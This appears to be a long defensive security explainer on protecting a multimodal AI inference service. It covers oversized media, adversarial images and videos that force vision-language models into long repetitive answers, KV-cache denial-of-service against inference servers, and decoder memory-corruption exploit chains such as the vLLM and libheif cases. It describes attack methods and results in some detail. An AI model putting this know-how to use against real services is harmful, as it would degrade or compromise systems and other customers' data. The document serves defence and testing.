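Compressed audio files can also expand. vLLM's transcription function limited compressed uploads to 25 MB, but OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a 25 MB file that held about 8.7 hours of audio. The audio decoded to 5.7 GB, and joining the decoded pieces raised peak memory to 14.9 GB. The software had a 30-second setting for audio clips but applied it only after decoding the whole file.

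GitLab's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) explains that some versions of vLLM read the entire upload into memory before checking it against the 25 MB limit. The customer still received the correct refusal, so a test that checked only the response would have passed. Testers also need to record the worker's peak memory and how long it took to refuse the file.

### Checks in the right order

A service can avoid most of these failures by checking a file in this order:

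1. Stop reading the upload once it exceeds the size limit.
2. Read the header, which states the dimensions, duration and number of streams, and refuse anything outside the limits.
3. Estimate the whole job's pixels, frames and seconds of sound, and compare them with a budget.
4. Count the real quantities during decoding, and stop when they reach the budget.
5. Enforce limits on memory and time from outside the process that decodes the file.

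OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* suggests reading the upload in chunks and stopping no more than one byte over the limit, since that extra byte is enough to show that the file is too large.

Checking the header uses few resources because the service hasn't yet set aside memory for the pixels. Suppose the example service limits each job to 100 billion decoded pixels. The shop's video needs about 60 billion, so it passes. A video of the same length and frame rate at 8192×4320 would need just over a trillion, so the service refuses it before decoding a frame. At 24 frames a second, the limit allows about 33 minutes of 1920×1080 video or just under two minutes at the larger size.

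The count during decoding guards against files with false headers. The vLLM security guide gives an audio example. vLLM now limits decoded sound to 600 seconds, but it calculates the duration from the sample rate in the header. If the stated rate is ten times too high, an hour of sound appears to last six minutes and passes. A second limit of 256 MiB of decoded data blocks such a file, because an hour of single-channel sound at 48,000 samples a second takes 691 MB.

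vLLM's protection for video is less complete. When a customer sends an ordinary video file, the current code adds the decoded frames to a memory budget only after decoding them. By then the server has already used the memory. The vLLM code for decoding on a GPU has a better design: each job reserves the memory it needs from a shared pool before decoding, waits if too little is free, and fails at once if it needs more than the whole pool. The pool does not keep waiting jobs in order, though, so a large job may wait while smaller ones that arrived later go ahead. An operator would still want a limit on how much of the pool one customer can hold.

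The outer limits protect the service when all the earlier checks fail. The operating system can cap a worker's memory and stop the worker if it exceeds the cap, whatever the decoder's code does. This works best when each worker handles one job, because stopping it then loses only that job. If decoding runs inside the inference server, exceeding the cap may shut down the server and lose everyone's requests. The workers' combined caps must also fit within the machine's memory, so a machine with 64 GB cannot safely run 40 workers that may each use 2 GB.

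On a busy machine, a limit on elapsed time can stop an ordinary job that spent most of that time waiting for a processor. A limit on processor time avoids this but won't stop a worker that is stuck waiting for data, so the operator needs both limits. The job queue should also not automatically restart a job that a limit has stopped, because one bad file could then bring down one worker after another.

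These checks must cover every way into the decoder. vLLM uses three different functions to load web links, data inside a request and local files. If each function has its own copy of the checks, a programmer can easily forget one, as happened with the JPEG stills. A single shared function that every path must call before decoding is safer. Testers can verify that the checks cover every path by sending the same over-budget clip through each one in every accepted format, then comparing the refusals and the peak memory. They should repeat the test whenever the service adds a path or a format.

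### When a legitimate file exceeds the budget

The main objection to strict budgets is that real customers have large files. In a 2018 discussion of img2pdf, a program that turns images into PDFs, a user reported that a scan of an 1875 map had triggered Pillow's limit and left an empty PDF. The developer considered adding a switch to disable the limit. Training also failed on a 341-megapixel image for users of nerfstudio, which builds 3D scenes from photographs, and a contributor proposed removing the limit.

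Removing the limit may be reasonable for people who process their own pictures on their own computers, since they would only crash their own work. On a shared service, removing it would expose every other customer to those crashes. The examples do show that people look for a way to turn off a limit that is too low for real use. Operators should check a proposed limit against a few months of real uploads before enforcing it.

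Some services shrink large media instead of refusing them. *Multimodal Data Processing*, from the manual for the model-training tool VeOmni, describes a fixed total number of pixels for each video, so a video with more frames gets a lower resolution per frame. Shrinking limits the model's work but saves little decoding, because the service usually has to decode a frame before shrinking it.

Shrinking also affects accuracy. Hugging Face's *Optimize multimodal deployments with vLLM* says that using fewer frames saves memory, while more frames help a model understand how events unfold. Dvir, in *max_pixels is a token budget in disguise*, found that the best pixel limit depends on the size of the object the user wants to find. For example, a model may be able to identify a lorry in a reduced picture but not read its number plate.

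Customers with a huge map or a day of footage would be better served by a separate class of job with a larger budget. These jobs would run a few at a time on workers with more memory, priced by decoded pixels. Long videos can also be split into segments that each fit the ordinary budget, although the model may then miss connections between events in different segments. The service has to charge all the segments to the same customer, or customers could get around the budget by splitting their files.

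## Images and videos that prolong the model's answer

A file can pass every check on pixels, frames and seconds of sound and still cause a lot of extra work, because those checks limit the model's input but not the length of its answer. An energy-latency attack exploits this with an ordinary-looking request whose altered input makes the model run longer and use more power.

### How a picture can delay the end of an answer

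Each extra token in an answer takes another pass through the model and more space in the KV cache. The answer ends when the model produces an end token or the answer reaches the server's length limit. At every step, the model assigns the end token a probability. If that probability were a constant p, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, so lowering p from 2.5 per cent to 0.25 per cent would lengthen the average answer from 40 tokens to 400.

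In real models, the probability of the end token, which stops the answer, changes from step to step. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, found that in four open vision-language models this token is much more likely after punctuation than after an adjective. The image also affects the probability, because its tokens stay in the model's context throughout the answer. A slight change to the pixels can therefore lower the probability at every step.

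Fu and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

maximise N(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, N(x′) the number of tokens in the answer and ε the largest change allowed. In their main experiments, no colour value could move by more than about 3 per cent of its range, which is hard to see.

The answer's length, N, is hard to maximise directly because most small changes to a picture don't affect it. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead lower the probability of the end token, which changes smoothly with each pixel. Without the weights, the attacker has to submit altered pictures and measure the answers. In both cases, the longest answers tend to come from models that get stuck repeating themselves until the server stops them.

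### From sponge examples to hostile videos

The survey by Gu and colleagues covers the early work. In 2021, inputs called "sponge examples" made some language models use about thirty times as many resources and increased one translator's response time from a millisecond to six seconds. Verbose Images applied the idea to vision-language models in 2024 and made their answers about eight times longer on average.

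LingoLoop goes further, with an attacker who has full access to the weights. On ordinary photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions grew from 67 tokens to 1,020 under a limit of 1,024. InternVL3-8B was more resistant and went from 76 to 554. Fu and colleagues also varied the limit for the Qwen model, whose normal answers in that test averaged 68 tokens and took 2.6 seconds:

| Limit on the answer (tokens) | Length under attack | Growth in tokens | Time | Growth in time |
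|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 3.8× | 10.2 s | 3.9× |
| 512 | 512 | 7.6× | 17.8 s | 6.8× |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 15.1× | 32.4 s | 12.5× |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 30.2× | 69.5 s | 26.7× |

The attack made the model keep generating until it reached the output limit. The paper's headline figure of 367 times as many tokens comes from raising that limit to about 32,000, so it reflects the very high limit as much as the strength of the attack.

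These attacks were designed for single pictures and barely work on video models, which combine information from many frames. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, overcame this with a small patch that replaces the same part of every frame. They trained it once, using the target model's weights, and could then add it to videos it had never been trained on. They tested it on three open video models, which answered questions about driving footage and general subjects with a limit of 512 tokens. In the most extreme case, answers grew from 2 tokens to 411, more than 205 times as long, but those questions called for a yes or no, so almost any sentence would have been a large increase. On general questions, the same model's answers grew from 31 tokens to 463.

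Tang and colleagues report a latency increase of more than 15 times, but their results show one model taking 15.57 seconds instead of 0.16, which is about 97 times as long. They seem to have mistaken the 15.4 added seconds for a ratio.

Both of these attackers need the model's weights. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only finished answers, which is much closer to the position of a paying customer of the example service. The method searches for small altered areas that lengthen the answer, then makes the changes less visible while keeping most of the effect. On four open models, answers to ordinary photographs took between 48 and 293 per cent longer.

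Xing and colleagues also tried three commercial models, with at most 500 queries for each:

| Model | Increase in answer length | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29× |

These effects are far smaller than the main results reported for open models, but the attack needs very little access. At 60 requests a minute, 500 queries take just over eight minutes. The response times are harder to interpret because Claude's answers grew the least but slowed down the most. This suggests that something besides length contributed, perhaps network delays or the provider's queue.

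### More tokens, more time and harm to other customers

An increase in tokens doesn't translate directly into an increase in time. Roughly,

T ≈ T₁ + N × t

where T₁ is the wait for the first token, N the number of tokens and t the time for each. Suppose the example service takes one second to produce the first token and 0.03 seconds per token. A 40-token answer takes 2.2 seconds and a 256-token answer 8.7 seconds, so 6.4 times the tokens means only 3.9 times the delay. If decoding the video takes another ten seconds, the whole job takes just 1.5 times as long.

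A slow answer does not necessarily delay other customers' requests. Xing and colleagues timed their open models one request at a time on a dedicated GPU, so their results do not measure the effect on other customers. Most figures in this field have the same limitation because they compare one altered input with one clean input.

A single customer can still suffer if requests depend on each other. Tang and colleagues simulated a car that asks about its camera feed at regular intervals and can't start a new question until the previous answer is complete. If a shop's live camera worked like this, with a question every 5 seconds and answers that took 15.57 seconds, the delay would grow by 10.57 seconds with each answer, and the tenth would be almost two minutes late. That would be a serious failure for the shop, though the service's other customers might not notice any delay.

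### Why the server may be the better target

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that attacks on answer length mostly hurt the attacker. Their reason is continuous batching: a long answer occupies only one of the server's B places, so short requests can still use the others. If the server has spare capacity and enough memory, they calculate that one hostile request adds at most

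(time to read the hostile prompt) / B

to another customer's expected wait for a first token. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 0.1 seconds to read, the extra wait is about 6 milliseconds.

They tested this on vLLM with Qwen3-8B, a text model, on one GPU. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were hostile, ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for a first token. Later tokens came about 7 per cent more slowly, because all running requests share the same memory bandwidth.

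The protection breaks down when the KV cache fills up. vLLM's default scheduler admits requests in order, so one that doesn't fit blocks smaller ones behind it. If running requests need more memory than remains, the server evicts one and later recomputes its work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the cache nearly full and causes both problems. It raised the mean wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar.

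This is good evidence that shared memory is the weak point, but some attacks that only lengthen the answer also did serious damage in the same experiments. ExtendAttack, which uses text prompts to lengthen a model's reasoning, raised the wait on Gemma3 from 0.13 to 10.6 seconds without tracking the state of the server. On a DeepSeek model it did more harm than the plain-text version of the new attack (13.3 seconds against 5.3). On SGLang, another inference server, a simple looping attack also did more harm than the new one on Gemma3. These results suggest that long answers do little harm to other users while memory is free, but a great deal once they fill it.

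All of these experiments used text prompts. Video makes memory more of a concern, because the example service's 32 frames already take 8,256 tokens of cache for each request. Even a 1,024-token answer adds only an eighth to that, but it keeps the frames in memory for longer. Consider a customer who sends one request a second, with the timings assumed earlier:

| Answer length | Time per request | Requests in progress | Frame tokens in the cache |
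|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 2.2 s | 2.2 | 18,000 |
| 256 tokens | 8.7 s | 8.7 | 72,000 |
| 1,024 tokens | 31.7 s | 31.7 | 262,000 |

A limit of four jobs in progress would hold this customer to about 33,000 frame tokens, whatever the pictures did to the answers.

Wang and colleagues consider several safeguards of this kind. A memory quota for each paying organisation, rather than each account, stops any one organisation from filling the cache. The scheduler could also let small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit, or evict the largest user of memory first. These scheduling changes may make honest customers with long videos wait longer or lose work more often. More hardware also helps. An attack of fixed strength no longer worked when the model was spread over eight GPUs, though a better-funded attacker could mount a stronger one.

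### What a cap on length achieves

The most dependable defence is a hard cap on the number of tokens the model may generate. Its effect is easy to calculate:

maximum growth = cap / normal length

If a normal answer takes 40 tokens and the cap is 256, an attack can make the answer at most 6.4 times as long. A cap of 80 would limit it to twice as long. The cap works without knowledge of how the image prolongs the answer and without having to tell attacks from honest requests, but it can cut honest answers short.

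Many operators set output limits far higher than they need. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits between 500 and 600 tokens, well above the length of typical translations. A service can instead set a limit for each task. A yes-or-no question about a video needs only a handful of tokens, so a limit of 512 lets an attacker force hundreds of extra tokens without benefiting the customer.

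The cap on output tokens has to stop generation, not just trim the finished answer. It also has to count the hidden reasoning that some models generate before the visible answer, which can run to many thousands of tokens. If the service captions each scene separately, it needs a cap on the total, since 200 captions of 256 tokens each come to 51,200 tokens.

Wang and colleagues report one case in which tight limits weakened their attack. Llama-3.1-8B, which had a maximum context of 8,192 tokens in their set-up and tended to stop early, took no longer to produce its first token. They call the remaining slowdown minimal, but the time for each later token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, which a customer reading a long answer would notice. They also doubt that hard limits will last, because customers increasingly want models that can handle very long documents.

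A single output cap for every job works poorly when some jobs are transcripts. Twenty minutes of speech at 150 words a minute comes to 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens. A cap of 256 tokens would cut the transcript off after about 77 seconds, while a cap of 4,000 on every job would let a 40-token answer grow a hundredfold. The service can instead set the cap according to the length of the audio. A 30-second segment at the same speed needs about 100 tokens, so a cap of 200 leaves room for fast speakers and limits growth to about double.

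Summaries have no such natural measure. If the model describes a day of shop footage in chronological order, a cap may cut off the description of a theft at closing time. The service should therefore mark every answer that reached the cap, and customers' programs shouldn't automatically resubmit those jobs.

### Detecting repetition, fixing the format and altering the input

Since many prolonged answers are repetitive, operators might try to detect or discourage repetition. Fu and colleagues tried mild penalties on repeated words, but LingoLoop still reached the output limit every time. Forbidding any repeated pair of tokens also failed to stop the attack, and it tripled the length of answers to clean pictures, from 68 to 207 tokens, presumably because the model had to find new ways to say ordinary things.

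Xing and colleagues used a stronger penalty against ChronoPatch. The penalty shortened answers to the attack by 45 per cent on one model and 66 per cent on another, but it also changed 94 of 100 ordinary answers on the first model and 51 of 100 on the second. The average length of ordinary answers stayed about the same, so some of those changes may have been harmless rewording. Stopping an answer once it became repetitive shortened answers to the attack by only 27 and 36 per cent, because the rule triggered on fewer than a third of them. Ordinary answers can also be repetitive. For example, a log of an empty shop may contain "no activity" hundreds of times.

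General safety filters don't help against these attacks. Two filter models that Fu and colleagues tested rated all 50 hostile exchanges as harmless. That is correct in a sense, since a long description of a teddy bear contains nothing dangerous.

Structured outputs restrict the model to a fixed format, such as one label from a list. This should work very well for tasks that suit such a format, because an attacker can't prolong an answer that must be "yes" or "no". A free-text field can still run long, and a list of detected objects can go on indefinitely unless the format limits its length. A cap on output length may also cut a structured answer off halfway, leaving output that the customer's program can't read.

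The service can alter the picture before passing it to the model. Xing and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, random resizing with padding, and coarser pixel values on one model. The extra answer length fell from 111 per cent to between 45 and 68 per cent, depending on the method. This reduction is useful because many services do such processing anyway, but unlike a cap on answer length, it doesn't guarantee a limit, and heavier processing would reduce accuracy.

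### Which results apply to a media-analysis service

LingoLoop's largest increases in answer length are the least likely to carry over to the example service, which resizes pictures, decodes compressed video and passes on 32 frames with its own prompt. The attacker needs the model's weights, so a service that runs a well-known open model is more exposed than one with a private model. When Fu and colleagues tried their hostile pictures on a larger model, answers grew by 1.5 to 1.8 times instead of the 7 to 15 times seen on some of the original models. Pictures made to fill 2,048 tokens in answer to one question produced about 550 to 610 when the question was reworded, and a customer of the example service can't see its prompt. Fu and colleagues didn't test resizing or compression as defences, but both seem likely to weaken faint changes to individual pixels.

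VidDoS is more likely to work on video because its patch is in every frame, including all 32 that the model sees, whereas sampling would usually miss a single hostile frame. The attack was stronger with fewer frames, with answers averaging 371 tokens at 8 frames and 173 at 16. Its main weakness is that the patch works poorly on videos of other subjects. A patch trained on one set of driving videos produced 487 tokens on another set, but only 63 on general videos. An attacker would therefore need the right model and similar footage. The patch would also have to survive video compression, which the reported experiments don't test.

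ChronoPatch has the smallest effects on commercial models but makes the most realistic assumptions. Its attacker can run the search by querying the service itself, so the search favours changes that survive the service's resizing and prompt. The JPEG and blurring tests don't measure this, because they processed the pictures only after the search had finished. However, the published attack works on still pictures and needs a new search for each one. Larger models are also harder to attack. Within 500 queries, the search pushed answers to the token limit for 92 per cent of pictures on a 2-billion-parameter model and 36 per cent on a 32-billion-parameter one.

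An operator of such a service should plan for an ordinary customer to make answers up to about twice as long, and for someone who has the same open model to make them reach the cap. Testers can check the second case without making a hostile picture. On a test copy of the service, the operator turns off the end token for one account, so that all its answers run to the cap, while a second account sends ordinary clips. If the second account's clips still finish in the promised time at the highest permitted load, no picture from the first account could have made them late by prolonging its answers.

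## Memory errors in image and video decoders

The hostile files described so far make a service slow or expensive. Files that exploit a memory error in a decoder can be more dangerous, because they may let the sender run commands on the machine that opens them (remote code execution). The example service's second claim therefore requires a worker to stay contained even after such a file has compromised it.

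Most decoders are C or C++ programs. These languages are fast but do not normally check that a program stays inside the memory it has reserved. Media formats make mistakes easy because a file declares its own dimensions, colour depth and layout, and the decoder uses these to calculate how much memory to reserve. An attacker can declare a combination that no camera would produce and that the programmer never considered. There are also many formats. FFmpeg, a library used in much of the world's video software, reads hundreds, and a service that uses it with default settings accepts many that no customer needs.

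### Why an attacker usually needs two flaws

A program keeps much of its working data on the heap, a region of memory from which it takes blocks as it needs them. In a heap overflow, the program writes past the end of a block and overwrites whatever comes next. Overwriting picture data only makes a few pixels come out wrong, but if the overwritten data includes the address of code that the program will run later, an attacker can replace the address and choose what runs instead.

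The attacker then has to know which address to write. Operating systems make this hard with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's code and data at random addresses each time it starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program.

An information leak, which exposes some of a program's memory to an outsider, can defeat address space layout randomization. One leaked address may be enough, because the parts of a library stay the same distance apart wherever the system loads it.

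If a server restarts with a new memory layout after every crash, and n layouts are equally likely, an attacker needs n attempts on average. For the vLLM flaw described below, n was about 4 billion without the leak and about 8 with it. At one attempt a second, ignoring restart time, the attack would take an average of about 127 years without the leak and 8 seconds with it.

Some attacks work without a leak. For example, an overflow might change a stored setting instead of an address, and some software runs with randomisation switched off. Even an overflow that only crashes the worker threatens availability, so testers should report any overflow, whether or not they also find a leak.

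### vLLM's undersized buffer

vLLM had both kinds of flaw in the versions covered by NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published in February 2026. The leak was in an error message. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the Pillow library raised an error, and vLLM returned the error's full text to the sender. The text included the memory address of the object that held the upload. Python includes such addresses by default to help programmers find bugs.

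vLLM decoded videos with OpenCV, a computer-vision library that came with its own copy of FFmpeg. The overflow was in that copy's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames.

Video files often store brightness at full resolution but each of the two colour channels at half the width and half the height, because people see less detail in colour. The decoder reserves a separate buffer for each of these three planes. JPEG 2000 lets a file state which channel is which, and FFmpeg followed that statement without checking that the data would fit. A hostile file could therefore make it write the brightness plane into a buffer meant for colour. For a frame of W by H pixels, with one byte per value, the excess is

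W·H − (W/2)·(H/2) = ¾·W·H

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives the example of a 150×64 frame. The decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, so 7,200 bytes chosen by the attacker go into neighbouring memory.

The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only on servers that ran a video model. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because a default installation requires no login. Requiring an API key gave little protection because, according to OSV, one route processed the video before checking the key.

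Version 0.14.1 removed addresses from the error messages and updated OpenCV to a patched release, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the video model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that met the company's standards for ease of use and stability.

An up-to-date decoder alone would have broken this chain. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the public record of the FFmpeg flaw, lists only versions before 8.0 as affected. It dates from 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM entry. Refusing JPEG 2000 video would also have broken the chain, and few customers would have noticed.

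Sanitizing the error messages would have made a takeover far less likely, but the overflow could still have crashed the server. Sanitizing them all was also hard. Debian's *CVE-2026-54236* describes several other parts of vLLM, including live transcription, that returned unsanitized error text until version 0.23.1rc0.

The old decoder was inside OpenCV, which was inside vLLM, so an operator could easily have missed it. Updating the machine's own copy of FFmpeg would not have replaced it, and even that copy might have stayed vulnerable after an update. Linux distributions usually keep an older version of each program and backport fixes to it, copying them in one by one. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) marks the fix for three older releases as ignored, giving the reason "backport too intrusive".

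### HEIF Heist and the OpenAI forum

A second case began in July 2026 with libheif, a library that reads AVIF images and the related HEIC format, which iPhones use to save photos. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they used a flaw in libheif to enter OpenAI's community forum. They work for Hacktron, which sells security testing.

The forum ran on Discourse, an open-source program whose developers had already tried to keep uploads away from a risky decoder. After a serious flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick in 2016, a Discourse developer reported in the forum thread *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714* that they had replaced ImageMagick's image check with a library called FastImage. But FastImage could not read HEIC files. By 2026 Discourse was passing them to ImageMagick for conversion, and ImageMagick passed them to libheif.

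The libheif developers had changed the faulty code the year before without describing the change as a security fix. Discourse's software container used Debian's package of libheif, an older version that lacked the change. On 23 July, the researchers asked an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to look for security problems in the installed package, and it found that the change was missing.

It is not certain which catalogued flaw this was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, identifies it as CVE-2026-32882. However, Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a flaw that can crash a program or leak its memory, while rootxharsh and colleagues also report writes outside the block. Debian was slow to update the library. *DSA-6417-1* fixed twelve libheif flaws, and Cornelißen dates it to 8 August, two weeks after the break-in.

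Address randomisation delayed the attack. On 24 July, Opus 4.8 produced an exploit that worked only with randomisation switched off, and several more sessions failed to make it reliable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. According to Cornelißen, the new model produced an exploit that worked on a local test machine within three hours, and by the next morning the researchers controlled the forum's server.

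The researchers needed another flaw to get further. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the login tokens carried more permissions than a forum needs. The researchers used this to take over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of these accounts had access to internal code. Less than 72 hours after starting, the researchers opened a harmless pull request (a proposed change) in OpenAI's main internal repository as proof. OpenAI fixed the login flaw about 14 hours after their first report. It later pointed out that its bug-bounty rules had excluded the forum from testing.

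The researchers demonstrated less damage than they could have done. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, which presents the wider research, reports that the bug "could have allowed" a dump of OpenAI's private repositories, among other things. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found limited reading of repository metadata and code changes, and no confirmed access to Slack messages.

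### How far the libheif flaws reached

Hacktron spent the following weeks looking for other products that used the same library. Its list includes Slack, Meta's main apps, GitHub Enterprise and Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Next.js was the most exposed because an attacker did not need an account. Story, Rahal and Silbermann (2026) confirm in *August 2026 Security Release* that a hostile AVIF image could run code on a Next.js server. They switched off AVIF processing until the libheif fix had spread. Astro, another web framework, had the same problem because it also used the image-processing package Sharp, according to Averlon's *GHSA-26w7-cxv4-gfx2*.

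Hacktron says that AI agents cut the time from first probing a service to running code on it to between one and three days. Hacktron sells security tests, so it benefits when such attacks seem quick and common. The notices for Next.js and Astro support its account of the flaws, but the one-to-three-day figure comes only from Hacktron. The researchers also say that "skilled human guidance remained important". An operator should still plan for an attack within days of a flaw becoming known, since monthly updates would be too slow even if the real figure were a week.

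Some of the attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, and the image software crashed repeatedly along the way. Cornelißen reports that, as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed. The example service's limit of 60 requests a minute would do little to stop such an attack, because it allows 3,000 uploads in 50 minutes. An alarm on repeated decoder crashes from one account could go off within the first few crashes.

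### Memory that leaks through pictures

Hacktron did not publish its exploit, so Adrian Tiron of the security firm Fortbridge studied how such an attack could work against WordPress, the website software. In *WordPress libheif RCE*, Tiron (2026) used a different libheif flaw. The library reserved one byte for each value in a colour plane but wrote two, so the data ran past the end of the buffer.

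WordPress makes smaller copies of each uploaded image, and another flaw leaked some of the server's memory into those copies as pixels. Tiron downloaded the copies, worked out the memory addresses from the pixel values and used them in a later upload.

The attack succeeded after 6 of 8 fresh server starts on Ubuntu and 22 of 24 on Debian. It works only against the two exact software combinations Tiron measured, and the attacker needs a WordPress account that can upload files. It shows that an attacker can get past address randomisation without seeing any error messages.

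Other libheif flaws leak memory in the same way. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47247* describes two bugs that together can leak enough memory to defeat address randomisation. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-32814*, thumbnails may contain other users' login tokens or parts of their images. In a media-analysis service, such leaks also threaten the third claim, tenant separation, even if the attacker never runs any code.

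A service that returns thumbnails or still frames is therefore more exposed than one that returns only labels. Testers should list every output that depends on the decoder's memory, including error messages, previews and cropped pictures of detected objects.

### Making an inventory of decoders

Testers first need to know which decoders the service runs, and the usual lists of software dependencies are not enough. Cornelißen points out that Discourse's list did not include libheif because the library came with ImageMagick and the underlying Debian system. According to Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c*, most people who use Sharp rely on prebuilt binaries, which include their own copy of libheif.

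The dependable way to identify a service's decoders is to open its production container, send it one ordinary file of each accepted type, and record which libraries the worker loads. Some libraries are built into a larger program and do not appear as separate files, so testers also need to read the build settings or check the program's version details. The resulting list should give each decoder's version, its origin and which uploads can reach it, because a service may have two copies of FFmpeg with only one patched.

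Testers then compare each version with the known flaws. A version number alone can mislead them, as libheif shows:

| libheif version | CVE-2026-32882 | CVE-2026-84383 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19.8-1 (Debian 13, original package) | Vulnerable | Not affected |
| 1.19.8-1+deb13u1 (Debian 13, security update) | Fixed | Not affected |
| 1.22.0 (from the developers) | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 1.23.2 (from the developers) | Fixed | Fixed |

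A scanner that checks only for version 1.22.0 or later, because that release fixed the first flaw, would wrongly report Debian's patched package as vulnerable. An operator who upgraded to 1.22.0 to remove that flaw would have introduced the second, the one behind the Next.js case. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) lists the versions affected by the second flaw as 1.22.0 up to 1.23.2.

Fixes can also fail. Debian's *CVE-2026-47251* describes a libheif security check with an arithmetic error that could let a crafted file through. When a developer publishes a test file with a fix, testers can submit the file to an isolated copy of the service to confirm that the fix is present and works.

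Version checks miss any fix that nobody labelled as a security fix, and Hacktron's agent found one. Testers can use the same approach defensively by comparing the installed decoder's source code with the latest release and examining every change to a size calculation or bounds check, whatever its description says. An AI agent makes this practical for a library with thousands of changes, although a person still has to confirm which ones matter.

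### Fuzzing a decoder

To find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, testers use fuzzing, which means giving a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for errors. Random damage alone works poorly, because a decoder rejects most damaged files within the first few bytes. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets deeper:

1. The fuzzer starts with a collection of small, valid files.
2. It changes one of them slightly and passes it to the decoder.
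3. It records which parts of the decoder's code ran.
4. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

After millions of rounds, the collection contains files that exercise obscure combinations of features.

Many overflows do not cause a crash, so the fuzzer also needs a way to detect them. The 7,200 extra bytes in the vLLM case might overwrite data the decoder no longer uses, and decoding would finish normally. Testers therefore build the decoder with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program as soon as it reads or writes to one. The checker makes the decoder much slower, so operators use it in testing but not in production.

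AddressSanitizer misses some leaks because it does not detect reads of uninitialized memory. If a decoder allocates memory for a picture and fills only half of it, the other half may still hold someone else's data, and reading it stays within the allocated memory. MemorySanitizer checks for this kind of error. Testers can also decode the same file twice, filling newly allocated memory with different values each time. If the decoder should give identical results but the two pictures differ, uninitialized memory has probably reached the output.

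Fuzzing finds flaws only in the code it reaches. A fuzzer that starts with ordinary MP4 files is unlikely to produce a video made of JPEG 2000 frames, so the starting files need to include an example of every codec in every file container the service accepts. The test must also cover whatever the service does after decoding. Debian's *CVE-2026-62291* describes memory corruption that occurs when libheif decodes an image sequence and then re-encodes it, which a test of decoding alone would miss.

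Google's OSS-Fuzz project has fuzzed FFmpeg for years, so a tester with a week is unlikely to find much by repeating that work. The service's own code is a better target, especially the part that passes files between libraries.

AI systems have begun to find flaws that years of fuzzing missed. In August 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg and ImageMagick. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line about five million times without exposing the flaw. Tests can miss an error that occurs only with particular values, even when they run the line that contains it, but a model can work out those values by reading the code.

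Attackers can use the same models, so an operator should assume that its decoders contain flaws someone else could find, and its defences have to work against those flaws too.

### Patching and refusing formats

Updating decoders promptly stops attacks that use known flaws, including the vLLM chain and the attack on the forum, but the update has to reach the copy that the service uses. rootxharsh and colleagues warn that updating a self-hosted Discourse forum through its web page may leave the old libheif in place, and that operators need to rebuild the whole container. For a media-analysis service, this means rebuilding containers on a regular schedule, even when the operator's own code has not changed.

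A quick decoder update can change the model's results, because the new version may produce slightly different pixels. The operator therefore needs a set of test files to run before each release. That check should take hours at most, given how fast attackers can now work.

Refusing unneeded formats also protects against unknown flaws in their decoders. The example service could accept only the few video codecs that its customers' cameras produce. It should build its decoder without the others, because a filter in front of the decoder may misjudge what a file contains. A file can have the wrong extension, and a MOV file can hold video in many codecs.

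Refusing a format affects some customers more than others. Hardly anyone will miss JPEG 2000 video, but refusing HEIC would block photos straight from an iPhone. The service could ask customers to convert those photos first, which moves the risky decoding to a device that decodes only that customer's files.

### Decoders in safer languages

In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks each access to a block of memory. Writing 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer would cause an error instead of an overflow. The worker might still stop, so a malicious file could interrupt the service, but an attacker could not take control this way.

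Few services can yet decode everything with software written in memory-safe languages. Video decoders rely on hand-written assembly for speed, and the language's safety checks do not cover it. Replacing only the codec can also leave much of the risk in place. The libheif flaw behind the Next.js case was in code that handles transparency and scaling, which runs after the codec has decompressed the pixels.

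An operator can instead keep the existing C code and compile it to WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own block of memory. An overflow can still corrupt the decoder's data in that block, but it cannot write to the rest of the worker's memory. The decoder runs more slowly, and the operator would notice this on long videos because decoding is a large share of the total work. WebAssembly may therefore suit still images better.

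### The objection to re-encoding

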